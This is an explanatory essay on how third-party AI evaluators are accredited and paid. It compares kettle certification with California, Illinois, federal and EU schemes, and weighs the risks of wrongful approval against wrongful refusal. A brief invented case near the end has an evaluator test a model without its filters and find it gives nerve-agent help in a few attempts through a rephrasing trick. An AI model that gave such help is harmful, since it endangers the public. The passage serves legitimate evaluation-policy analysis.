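# Accrediting Third-Party AI Evaluators and Limiting Their Power to Refuse

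## How accreditation works and the two ways an evaluator can be wrong

In third-party AI evaluation, an outside organization (the evaluator) tests, audits or certifies an AI system or its developer's safety practices. Accreditation is a formal finding by another body (the accreditor) that an evaluator is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work. Governments have begun to license or designate private AI evaluators. Recent US laws and bills call them independent verification organizations. In the EU the nearest equivalent is the notified body, an organization that a member state designates to assess products before they go on sale.

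Other industries have worked this way for decades. The general term is conformity assessment, which *Building trust*, a handbook from the UN's industrial development agency (UNIDO), describes as the means of checking whether products and services meet people's expectations. *Delivering supply chain confidence*, a brochure from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), cites an OECD figure that 80% of trade involves some testing, calibration, inspection or certification. Anyone who wants to build a similar system for AI has to settle who counts as competent, who pays, whether small developers can afford it, and what happens when an evaluator rejects something it should have passed. The process is easiest to follow with a familiar product.

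### How a kettle gets its certificate

The Electrical Equipment Safety System (EESS), a regulatory scheme in Australia and New Zealand, sorts household electrical goods into three levels of risk. A sewing machine is level 2, and its supplier may rely on tests from any laboratory, including its own. EESS's *In-scope electrical equipment definitions, and risk levels* (2021) classes a kettle as a "liquid heating appliance" and puts it in level 3, the high-risk level, along with toasters and irons. A kettle needs a certificate from a recognized certifier, an entry in a national register and a compliance mark before anyone may sell it.

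The chain begins with a standard, in this case the local version of a text from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where national committees agree on technical requirements. These requirements can be very detailed. Under the edition in IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2012), a tester takes a kettle that fills through its spout, sets it on a 20° slope with the spout uppermost, and fills it to the maximum mark with water containing about 1% salt. The tester then adds another 15% of the kettle's capacity as fast as possible, and the kettle must still pass an electrical insulation test. It also must not spill when filled to its normal capacity and set on the same slope. IEC (2024) replaced that edition and added, among other things, surface temperature limits and requirements for handle strength. The committee also stated that the standard does not, in general,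 cover children playing with the kettle or people who cannot use it safely without supervision.

IEC does not issue certificates, and the 2012 edition of the standard assumes that qualified and experienced people will carry out the tests. For a level 3 product, those people must work in an accredited laboratory, according to EESS's *Testing and Testing Laboratories*, and their report should identify the type, model and batch, the standards, the tests and the results. The laboratory examines the kettle it is given, but trusts that this kettle is a fair sample of the ones the factory will ship and that the standard covers the dangers that matter.

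The certifier works mostly from documents. EESS's *Certification (General)* requires an applicant to send the test report, colour photographs of the product's inside and outside, images of the nameplate, technical documents, safety instructions and a fee. The applicant doesn't have to send a kettle, though the certifier may ask for one. So the certifier can check that the laboratory ran the right tests, that the results pass, and that all the documents describe the same product. It takes the measurements on trust, and usually the photographs too.

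EESS's *Recognised External Certification Scheme (RECS)* names eight certifiers. Each must be independent of anyone who makes, imports or sells the product, and may not act as a consultant to the applicant. However, the applicant chooses the certifier and pays it directly, so EESS requires certifiers to put the regulator's requirements first, even when that disappoints the customer. One of the main disputes about AI evaluators is whether such a rule can overcome the influence of the customer paying the fee. The certificate normally lasts five years. According to EESS's *Level 3*, it does not relieve the supplier of responsibility, because the supplier must separately declare that the kettle meets the standard and is safe.

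Accreditors oversee the laboratory and the certifier. In Australia, the National Association of Testing Authorities accredits laboratories, and a body called JASANZ accredits certifiers. An accreditor assesses each organization's staff, methods, records and independence, but leaves testing and certifying the kettle to them. It trusts that they work the same way on ordinary days as on the day of the assessment. EESS's *JASANZ Accreditation* explains that an accredited certifier must still apply to a government regulator for recognition before joining the scheme, and that this recognition lasts at most five years.

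Accreditors also recognize one another's accreditations across borders, so a report from an accredited laboratory abroad can support an Australian certificate. A single organization has run that arrangement worldwide since 1 January 2026, as IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) announced.

Three international standards govern the bodies in this chain:

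- ISO/IEC 17025, in the current edition from ISO/IEC (2017), requires laboratories to be competent, impartial and consistent in how they operate.
- ISO/IEC 17065, from ISO/IEC (2012), requires the same of bodies that certify products, processes or services, and lays out their steps from application through evaluation, review and decision to later surveillance, withdrawal and appeals. A replacement is close: DIN (2026), the German standards institute, took comments on the final draft until 28 October.
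- ISO/IEC 17011, which ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17011* summarizes, requires the same again of accreditors. They are normally non-profit, and they reassess the bodies under them regularly, as Cyber AB's *ISO 17011* notes.

All three describe what a well-run laboratory or certifier looks like in any field, and none mentions kettles. The kettle standard supplies the details of the test, such as the slope, the salt and the extra 15%. An accreditor can judge whether a laboratory is competent at testing kettles because that standard already sets out what the testing involves.

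### Four different kinds of check

People who write about AI tend to use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" interchangeably. In older industries, these terms refer to different activities, and passing one is little evidence of passing the others.

Testing means measuring something by a set method, as with the salt water. Inspection means examining an item against criteria, often at intervals; ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives the example of fire extinguishers. An audit of a management system checks whether a company has procedures for its work, whether staff follow them, and whether anyone corrects mistakes. A factory that consistently makes a badly designed kettle can still pass such an audit. Product certification is a formal statement that a particular product meets stated requirements, usually based on one or more of the other checks.

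All four have counterparts in AI. An evaluator is testing when it gives a model a set of hacking tasks, and inspecting when it checks whether a running service has the promised filters switched on. Checking whether a developer follows its own published safety policy is a management system audit. A developer could pass that audit honestly and still release a dangerous model if the policy is weak. A certificate for an AI system would have to name the requirements the system meets, which is difficult.

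### From the kettle to the model

In AI evaluation, a model or a developer's safety practices take the place of the kettle. The same organization often acts as both laboratory and certifier, so nobody independent reviews the test report before the decision. The accreditor may be a government agency that licenses evaluators directly, which would combine the jobs that JASANZ and the regulator do separately for kettle certifiers.

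The weakest part of accrediting AI evaluators is the standard, because test methods for AI are immature. NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration in the US Commerce Department, called the system of AI audits "still immature" and said that a requirement to audit every high-risk system might have to wait. Where auditors had no agreed standard to follow, it wanted them to show their work so that others could evaluate it, and it leaned towards certifying the auditors themselves. At a workshop later that year, summarized in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said there was no clear framework for telling which evaluators are trustworthy, and in what areas, which is what accreditation is meant to provide.

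Methods have moved on in the two years since, but Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, described a difficulty at the workshop that better methods only partly remove. AI systems are probabilistic, and it is hard to pin down their harmful effects or how these come about. A kettle that leaks on the slope once will leak there again, but a model might refuse a dangerous request ninety-nine times and comply on the hundredth, or comply as soon as someone rephrases it. A clean result therefore depends a good deal on how hard the evaluator looked, and if a second evaluator finds a problem, the first was not necessarily careless.

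The other difference is how quickly a model can change after the test. A kettle can change too, if the factory switches to a cheaper thermostat, and this is why ISO/IEC 17065 has steps for surveillance and for handling changes. But the kettle industry changes slowly. The last three editions of the IEC standard date from 2002, 2012 and 2024, and IEC advised countries to wait at least a year before adopting the 2012 edition, partly so that laboratories could equip themselves for the new tests. A developer can retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to new tools or loosen a filter within days, all without changing the model's name. It is then unclear what the certificate still covers. NTIA suggested checking developers' claims periodically after release as well as before it. This helps, but every repeat check costs money, and somebody has to decide how big a change triggers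 one.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

An evaluator can make two kinds of mistake. A wrongful approval means passing a system or developer that should have failed. A wrongful refusal means failing, blocking or indefinitely delaying one that should have passed.

"Should" is hard to define by the stated requirements alone, because a product can meet all of them and still be dangerous in a way the drafters did not foresee. The kettle standard allows for this, since a tester who finds another feature that makes the appliance less safe need not treat it as compliant. The gap between meeting the requirements and being safe is probably small for kettles, but AI has thinner requirements and a wider gap, so people will keep disagreeing about whether a refusal was wrongful even when they agree on the facts.

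Suppose makers submit 1,000 kettle designs, of which 40 are dangerous, and the evaluator catches 36 of the dangerous designs but also fails 5% of the safe ones. It has then approved 4 dangerous designs and refused 48 safe ones.

The 4 dangerous kettles that were certified will usually be discovered, because someone gets scalded, the kettle can be examined, and a public register links it to a certificate. The 48 safe kettles that were refused leave almost no evidence of the mistake. Shoppers never see them. Their makers know they are safe, but every maker of a refused kettle will insist that it was safe, including the makers of the 36 dangerous ones. Years of use without incident could settle the matter, but nobody can collect that evidence for a kettle that can't be sold.

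There are exceptions both ways. A wrongful approval can stay hidden for years if the harm is slow or someone conceals the cause, as when the French company PIP secretly filled breast implants with unapproved silicone while a notified body kept renewing its certificates. A wrongful refusal can surface if a second evaluator, or another country, passes the same product and it does well. A kettle maker refused by one certifier can presumably try one of the other seven, but the drawback is that the maker of a bad kettle can do the same. This comparison between evaluators never happens where the law leaves a developer only one gatekeeper, meaning someone whose approval it needs before release.

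Evaluators hear about wrongful approvals and are blamed for them, but wrongful refusals do them little harm, so a cautious evaluator has reason to refuse too much. How cautious it is depends on how much each error would hurt it, which economists can express as a threshold for approval. When applicants choose who gets their fees, evaluators also have a reason to approve. It is not obvious in advance which incentive is stronger, and the answer may well vary by industry.

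### Discretion over tests, judgments and time

A mistaken or biased evaluator can do more damage when its rules give it more discretion. It may have discretion over what to test, how to judge the result, and how long to take. A rule that restricts one of these can leave the others unrestricted.

The standard for kettles specifies nearly all of what to test. The tester may tilt the kettle by up to 5° in the spill test if in doubt, and the certifier may ask for a sample or more documents, but they have little other discretion. An AI evaluator without an agreed method chooses which dangers to look for, how many attempts to make, and whether to give the model tools or switch off its safeguards, so two competent evaluators could examine the same model and report on different things.

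Judging the result is also mostly mechanical for kettles, because the tester can see whether water comes out. IEC still left testers some room for judgment. They can reject an appliance that meets the text but has another feature that undermines its safety. They can also accept an unusual design that departs from the text if it is substantially equivalent, given what the requirements are meant to achieve. Without that second option, new products would fail merely for being new. Suppose instead that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack in 3 attempts out of 100. Without an agreed limit, the evaluator has to decide whether that is a failure, and the developer cannot know the decision beforehand.

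Discretion over how long an evaluation takes gets the least attention of the three. EESS lets each certifier set its own application process and fees, and with eight to choose from, a slow one will presumably lose customers. An evaluator without rivals doesn't face that pressure and can keep asking for more documents and tests, each of which may be reasonable on its own. A kettle maker can survive losing a season because a design can sell for years, but an AI developer may replace a model within months, so for a small company with one product, a delay that long can amount to a refusal. A delay is also harder to challenge than a refusal. ISO/IEC 17065 provides for complaints and appeals, but a developer can't appeal until the evaluator has made a decision.

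## The case for licensed evaluators that developers choose and pay

American lawmakers who want outside checks on AI have mostly chosen an arrangement in which developers choose and pay their evaluators, while a public body licenses the evaluators and can revoke the license of any that does poor work. Australia uses the same arrangement for kettles. Supporters believe it gives the public the skill and speed of private firms without having to take those firms on trust.

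Fathom, which sponsored California's law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), is one of the main advocates. Its paper *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* draws on the history of older professions. Before the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, American investors had no standard way to check a company's financial claims. Shared accounting rules and an oversight board followed over about seventy years, usually after something had gone wrong. Fathom wants similar institutions for AI in place before a disaster happens.

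### Why private firms might do it better

The first argument for private evaluators is that they can put together a different team for each job, and that rival firms can try different methods on the same problem. Evaluating an AI system takes people who understand evidence and independence, people who know how such systems fail, and often someone from the field where the system will be used. Fathom thinks the first two groups have had little contact. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence described a client in the car industry that feared its AI system would distract drivers. No existing test covered this, so her firm had to invent one.

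An agency would need many of those people on its own payroll. Fathom doesn't compare private firms with an agency directly, but the California Chamber of Commerce came close when it objected to an earlier version of the state's bill, under which a seven-member commission would have written safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the Chamber's complaint that seven people could not have the expertise to judge tests in medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The complaint applies to any single body that tries to write all the tests, although an agency can also hire contractors.

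Supporters also expect private evaluators to adapt faster. The Alliance for Secure AI told the committee that technical requirements written into a statute "risk becoming obsolete before implementation". The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, wanted the state to choose outcomes, such as safety and privacy, and let accredited experts verify whether AI systems achieve them.

The case for private evaluators over a government laboratory rests on hiring, speed and competition. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise as possible advantages of outside evaluators over purely internal reviews, but a government laboratory could offer both.

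Competition only helps if customers can recognize good work, and they mostly can't. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", and that accreditation is the first thing he would build. Without it, evaluators would presumably compete on price, or on how easy their evaluations are to pass. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives more weight to reputation, and points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books. But the risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving them.

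The view's holders admit that payment is a problem. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always suspect partiality in what he called "a pay-for-play business", and that accreditors exist to make everyone follow the same rules. So this view needs a strong accreditor more than the others do. It also has to deal with something Chowdhury mentioned about her own work, which is that she helps the client define what "good" means every single time, because clear standards don't exist. An evaluator in that position agrees the pass mark with the company that is paying. (Chowdhury, Brown and Sullivan all work for firms that would gain customers from a licensing system, although that doesn't make them wrong.)

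### California's SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the law, a small firm that tests whether models can help with biological weapons, for example, would apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to become an IVO. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, designation criteria and disciplinary procedures.

Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the firm must submit its qualifications, information that addresses the agency's criteria, and any documents the agency needs to verify the application. It must also submit the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The act lets firms compete on method because each firm proposes its own tests and the state decides whether they are good enough.

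In writing its criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an IVO:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the developer, with no operational or management dependence on it and no developer control over its conclusions.

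The rule on payment is firmer. An IVO may charge the developer "reasonable market rates", but may not accept terms that make the payment, or its size, depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for passing, but it does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO the next year for being too strict. An IVO can foresee that even if the contract doesn't mention it.

The agency's procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO must take account of failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts that impair independence, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. A firm that repeatedly failed models that were safe might fall under the last of these, but neither the list nor the rest of the act mentions wrongful refusal or delay.

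A designated IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, and on any changes to its funding or governance that bear on its independence. It does not have to report how many systems it passed or failed, or how those systems performed afterward. The agency could therefore keep trusting an IVO for years without learning how often it had been wrong.

Under another clause, the agency must avoid duplication where practicable by accepting audits and reports prepared for substantially similar requirements. This should eventually help developers that have already paid for an audit elsewhere. For now there is little duplication to avoid, because SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit in order to build, release or operate a system in California.

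The act also sets no date for the first designation. Anyone who hires an IVO gets an expert opinion. An audit that follows a standard identified under the act may also help in court, where it is relevant but not conclusive. Demand will have to come from customers, insurers or other laws. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the framework would help businesses see which assessors they could use, and called it a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits.

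The original bill was much stronger. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify and decertify AI models. A certificate would have given the developer a presumption of reasonable care if someone sued. A later version replaced this with the seven-member commission and two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and one for systems well above it. The Alliance for Secure AI and the Omidyar Network praised that version, but the legislature then dropped the commission and both levels. The final act leaves the agency to identify existing standards, with working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

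### The auditor registry in AB 1405

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must register with the same agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law, so it resembles a management system audit. A laboratory that only measures how well a model can hack would seem to fall outside the requirement.

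Registering is much easier than becoming an IVO. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor supplies its contact details, the laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies. The act doesn't require the agency to test the auditor's competence before registering it, and the public registry must state that registration is not an endorsement. So registration is not accreditation in any useful sense, though a customer might easily mistake it for that.

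The rules of conduct are more demanding. A registered auditor may not audit its own work, or have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship. The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The auditor's report must describe what it could not assess and any material gaps in its access. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years.

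An earlier version of the act barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final act only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the developer can wait until the report is finished.

Anyone may report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor after giving written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, and complaints against them go to the California Board of Accountancy. This suits the large accounting firms, which already have those procedures, though someone who can audit a company's controls may not know how a model fails.

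The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final act lets the agency charge registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and fees had to cover even the lower figure, each would owe $100,000 a year and would probably pass much of it on to developers.

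### Illinois and the draft federal act

California has an accreditor but doesn't require developers to hire an evaluator. Illinois does require it, but has no accreditor. Of the four schemes below, only the EU's AI Act lets an evaluator keep a system off the market.

| Scheme | Who approves the evaluator | Who must hire one | What can follow from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Nobody | No automatic legal effect |
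| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Publication, and possible penalties for breaking the law |
| Draft federal act | A federal center | Large frontier developers, twice a year | Report to the center, possible referral for enforcement |
| EU AI Act | A national authority | Makers of some high-risk systems | No certificate, so no lawful sale |

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act applies to large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, from 2028, hire a third party every year to audit whether the developer complies with that part of the law.

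The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bans pay that depends on results. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. But the bill creates no licence or register, so at first the developer decides whether its own auditor is competent.

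The audit is also fairly narrow. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses internal controls, but does not have to test the model. As with other management system audits, a weak framework could still pass. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, which outsiders can then criticize. The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer could combine California's designation with Illinois's audit duty by hiring a California-designated IVO for the Illinois audit, but neither law requires this.

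Other states are still working out their approaches. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law for IVOs, according to the Transparency Coalition. TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 813, listed an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut, and warned the California committee that developers could face several conflicting sets of "best practices". Evaluators could face a similar problem if each state required its own application.

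The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, dated 2 June. Section 112 would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, license IVOs. It would also require large frontier developers to retain one within a year of enactment and twice a year after that.

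An applicant would submit a plan for how it will check compliance, judge whether a developer controls risk adequately, prescribe and verify corrections, and keep up with the technology. Before granting a licence, the center's director would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would therefore weigh benefits against disasters that have mostly never happened, and two competent IVOs could easily disagree.

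The draft deals better with models that change after the test. If new information or a change to a model invalidates an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must tell the director within seven days. The developer then has seven days to respond, and must include the IVO's signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. The director could also order an extra audit to reproduce or validate earlier findings. Such an audit would be one of the few ways to catch an evaluator's mistakes in either direction, especially if a different IVO did it, though the draft doesn't require that.

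IVOs would have to disclose their funding and audit their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest, but section 112 leaves the detailed independence rules to the director. Unlike California and Illinois, it does not ban pay that depends on results. It also does not explain how a firm that relies on fees from a few large AI developers would show that it is independent of the industry.

The director would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, it lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation. No equivalent ground covers failing models that should have passed. An IVO would be largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, but it could still lose its whole business over a wrongful approval.

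A bad report would not by itself block a release. IVOs could refer violations to the US attorney general, and would have to do so within seven days if a developer's failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could pay up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, file the required report or keep records. The draft sets no penalty simply for rejecting an IVO's advice, although the director's regulations might require corrections in some cases. The public could not get the audit reports through freedom of information law, and the draft, unlike the Illinois act, does not require developers to publish a redacted copy. Section 112 would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, leaving little time to learn which IVOs do good work.

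### Notified bodies under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses private evaluators, called notified bodies, for some of the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission, not a notified body, supervises general-purpose models, which are the main concern of the American schemes.

Most developers of high-risk systems may assess themselves. For the uses the act lists in education, hiring, credit, policing, migration and the courts, among others, the developer checks its own quality management and technical documents and then declares that the system complies. Developers of biometric systems may do this only if they have fully applied the EU's harmonized standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, including when no such standards exist, they need a notified body. Missing standards therefore lead more developers to use outside evaluators when those evaluators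 have the least to test against.

AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, follows the assessment procedure in those laws. If the product needs a notified body, the same body can also examine the AI, provided it meets the AI Act's main requirements for competence and independence. Defenders of the EU system can reasonably argue that this spares a device maker a second evaluator and gives the job to people who know the product, though it is less clear whether those people know AI well enough.

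To become a notified body, an organization applies to the notifying authority in its country. It lists the assessments and types of AI system it wants to cover, and attaches an accreditation certificate, or other evidence if it has none. It must have enough qualified staff and liability insurance. It must also be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and may not have helped to design the system or sold advice about it. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the application included a certificate and two months if it didn't. The authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and the Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt.

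A biometric developer can normally choose any notified body in the EU, so a strict body may lose customers to a lenient one in another country. Developers of systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities don't have this choice, because a public supervisory authority assesses those systems. Certificates last at most four years for the uses listed in the act and five for AI in regulated products, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

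Member states could begin designating bodies in August 2025, a year before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start. In November 2025, with the standards running late, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus package, which would delay those duties until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, a notified body that hired staff for August 2026 could wait another 16 months before any biometric developer had to use it.

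## The case for evaluators assigned and paid by a neutral body

A developer can still replace a strict evaluator under the bans on results-based pay in California and Illinois. Some supporters of private evaluators think no license can fix this. They want a neutral body to choose the evaluator and pay it from a common fund financed by developers (the assignment model), instead of letting developers choose and pay the evaluator themselves (the client-pays model).

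They often point to credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling, and a bank that didn't get a AAA rating from one agency would simply go to another, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The US government had designated these agencies, so a license of sorts did not stop the shopping around. (Chowdhury's own clients hire her firm directly, so she is arguing against the way it has worked.)

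Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed an early version of this arrangement for AI. Each leading company would put perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, an amount they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. They also cite research on financial auditing showing that auditors' dependence on the client tilts findings towards management. Two more detailed designs followed in the autumn of 2026.

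### The clearinghouse

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that stands between developers and evaluators. It would first accredit evaluators against minimum benchmarks and standards. Developers that opt in would pay a fee to support the accredited evaluators, including new firms trying to enter the market. The clearinghouse would then assign an evaluator to each audit, so developers would never pick their own. The government would directly oversee the evaluators throughout.

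Garcia and Siegel Singh would rather have independent federal agencies oversee private evaluators than do the evaluating themselves. They think agencies could have taken on the job directly if not for two Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* ended the practice of judges deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, which makes an agency's technical judgment easier to overturn. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect more partisan influence on agencies as a result.

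An event in November supports their worry. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. But a federal clearinghouse under direct government oversight could get the same request. The design's main advantage is probably that private firms run the tests, so a White House that wanted a particular result would have to influence accreditation or assignment, which is harder than contacting the testers directly but still possible.

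### A separate fund administrator

Kalkar and colleagues divide the work between two bodies. An accreditor designates evaluators for defined kinds of work and reviews the quality of what they produce. It could be a government agency or a standalone institution, but it may not evaluate any AI system itself. A fund administrator collects the fees, then selects, assigns and pays the evaluators. Developers and evaluators would have no role in governing it.

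The fee is compulsory in this version. A law would make companies pay in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation their systems need and how complex it is. Most of the design's protections are in how the administrator spends the money:

- Evaluators bid for each job with a written plan that names the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
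- An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms, oversees the choice. It compares prices only among bids that are good enough on technique, security, expertise and staffing. If several qualify, rotation or competition settles it.
- The developer can object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but for no other reason.
- The administrator pays in stages, such as when the evaluator finishes collecting data and when it submits its final assessment. It does not see the findings.
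- A protected reserve pays for retests, replications and responses to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto that work.

Evaluators must not earn more for a favorable result or for finding more failures. People who worry about lenient evaluators tend to forget the second rule. An evaluator paid per failure would have a reason to refuse safe systems, so the assignment model would replace a bias toward approval with a bias toward refusal.

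Kalkar and colleagues call the findings "evidence, not verdicts" and would leave it to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to act on them.

### How far the funding precedents go

Kalkar and colleagues take the idea of a compulsory fee from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron and WorldCom scandals to oversee the auditors of public companies. The PCAOB must divide its annual fee among listed companies and securities brokers and dealers, and the SEC, the US securities regulator, must approve the amount. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, the fee for 2026 is $306 million, of which listed companies owe $280.3 million.

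However, that money pays for supervising audit firms, not for the audits. Each listed company still hires and pays its own auditor. The PCAOB is good evidence that a law can make an industry fund its overseer, but it has never had to match auditors to companies.

The PCAOB's recent history also gives reason to doubt that fees bring independence. CFO Dive reported that the SEC cut the board's 2026 fee by 18.4%, the chair's pay by 52% and other board members' pay by 42%. An SEC statement published on Mondo Visione said the fee "functions as a tax" on the companies that pay it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest protecting the accreditor from political shifts and salary caps, yet they want a public body to approve the fund's budget, just as the SEC approves the PCAOB's. Somebody has to stop a body with compulsory income from overcharging, but anyone with that power can also underfund it.

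The second precedent is the fees that American drug companies have paid since 1992 to fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. This shows that applicants can pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. But the only possible reviewer is a government agency that also makes the final decision, so we can learn little from this example about how to share work among competing private firms. The companies also run the trials themselves and the agency reviews the results, whereas an AI evaluator would often have to do the testing.

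The third is the "skilled person" review in the UK, in which the Financial Conduct Authority orders an independent review of a financial firm at the firm's expense. Kalkar and colleagues adapt it into a panel of other evaluators that would examine disputed findings. In the UK, though, either the regulator or the firm may appoint the reviewer, so some firms choose their reviewer as well as paying for the review. The regulator also orders these reviews case by case, and a system that works for occasional reviews may not cope with routine evaluations of a whole industry.

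Kalkar and colleagues list three other models. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, but the board depends on Meta to keep adding money to the trust. Clothing brands that join the International Accord pay for factory safety programs on a sliding scale, but joining is voluntary. The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution with money from the US government and carmakers, and has separate committees for research and review. It may be the closest of the six in spirit, because its sponsors do not control how the work is judged, but it produces research and has no license or certificate to withhold.

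### One assignment under both designs

Marram, an invented developer, sells a chemistry assistant to university laboratories. Someone needs to find out whether the assistant would help a user make a nerve agent. Three accredited evaluators, Alder, Birch and Cedar, could take the job.

Under the clearinghouse design, Marram opts in and pays a fee of, say, $150,000. The clearinghouse assigns Birch, although Marram would have preferred Cedar, which has a reputation for leniency. Birch tests the assistant under government oversight, takes its pay from the pooled fees and reports its findings. If Marram had expected a bad report, it could have stayed out and kept its money.

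Under the fund-administrator design, the law requires developers to pay the fee. Three evaluators bid for the job of testing Marram's system. Alder bids $240,000, Birch $200,000 and Cedar $90,000. The committee rejects Cedar's bid before looking at the price because Cedar's team has no chemist. Birch wins, but Marram shows that Birch's lead tester owns shares in a competitor, so the job passes to Alder. Marram has paid $150,000, and larger developers' fees cover the remaining $90,000.

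Alder now asks for a copy of the model without its safety filters. Marram offers records of past conversations instead, and the dispute goes to an arbitration authority, which sides with Alder and whose decision is final. Alder then gets useful help with the nerve agent in 4 of 500 attempts, all using the same wording trick. Marram retrains the model, and Alder tests it again, paid from the protected reserve. The full report goes to Marram and the accreditor, while the public gets a short statement of what Alder tested, the overall result and its limits. If Marram had disputed the finding, a panel of other evaluators would have reviewed it.

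This process is fairer than the client-pays model, but it could be slow. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading labs release a new model about every two months. If the bidding, the objection and the arbitration took three weeks each, Marram would spend nine weeks on procedure alone.

### Objections to a central assigner

A body that assigns every evaluation is itself a gatekeeper. If the law requires an evaluation, the developer must wait until the body assigns an evaluator. Evaluators would be under pressure to please the assigner instead of clients, because they could get work from nobody else. If the public blames the assigner mainly for wrongful approvals, the assigner may favor the strictest evaluators, and developers couldn't choose different ones.

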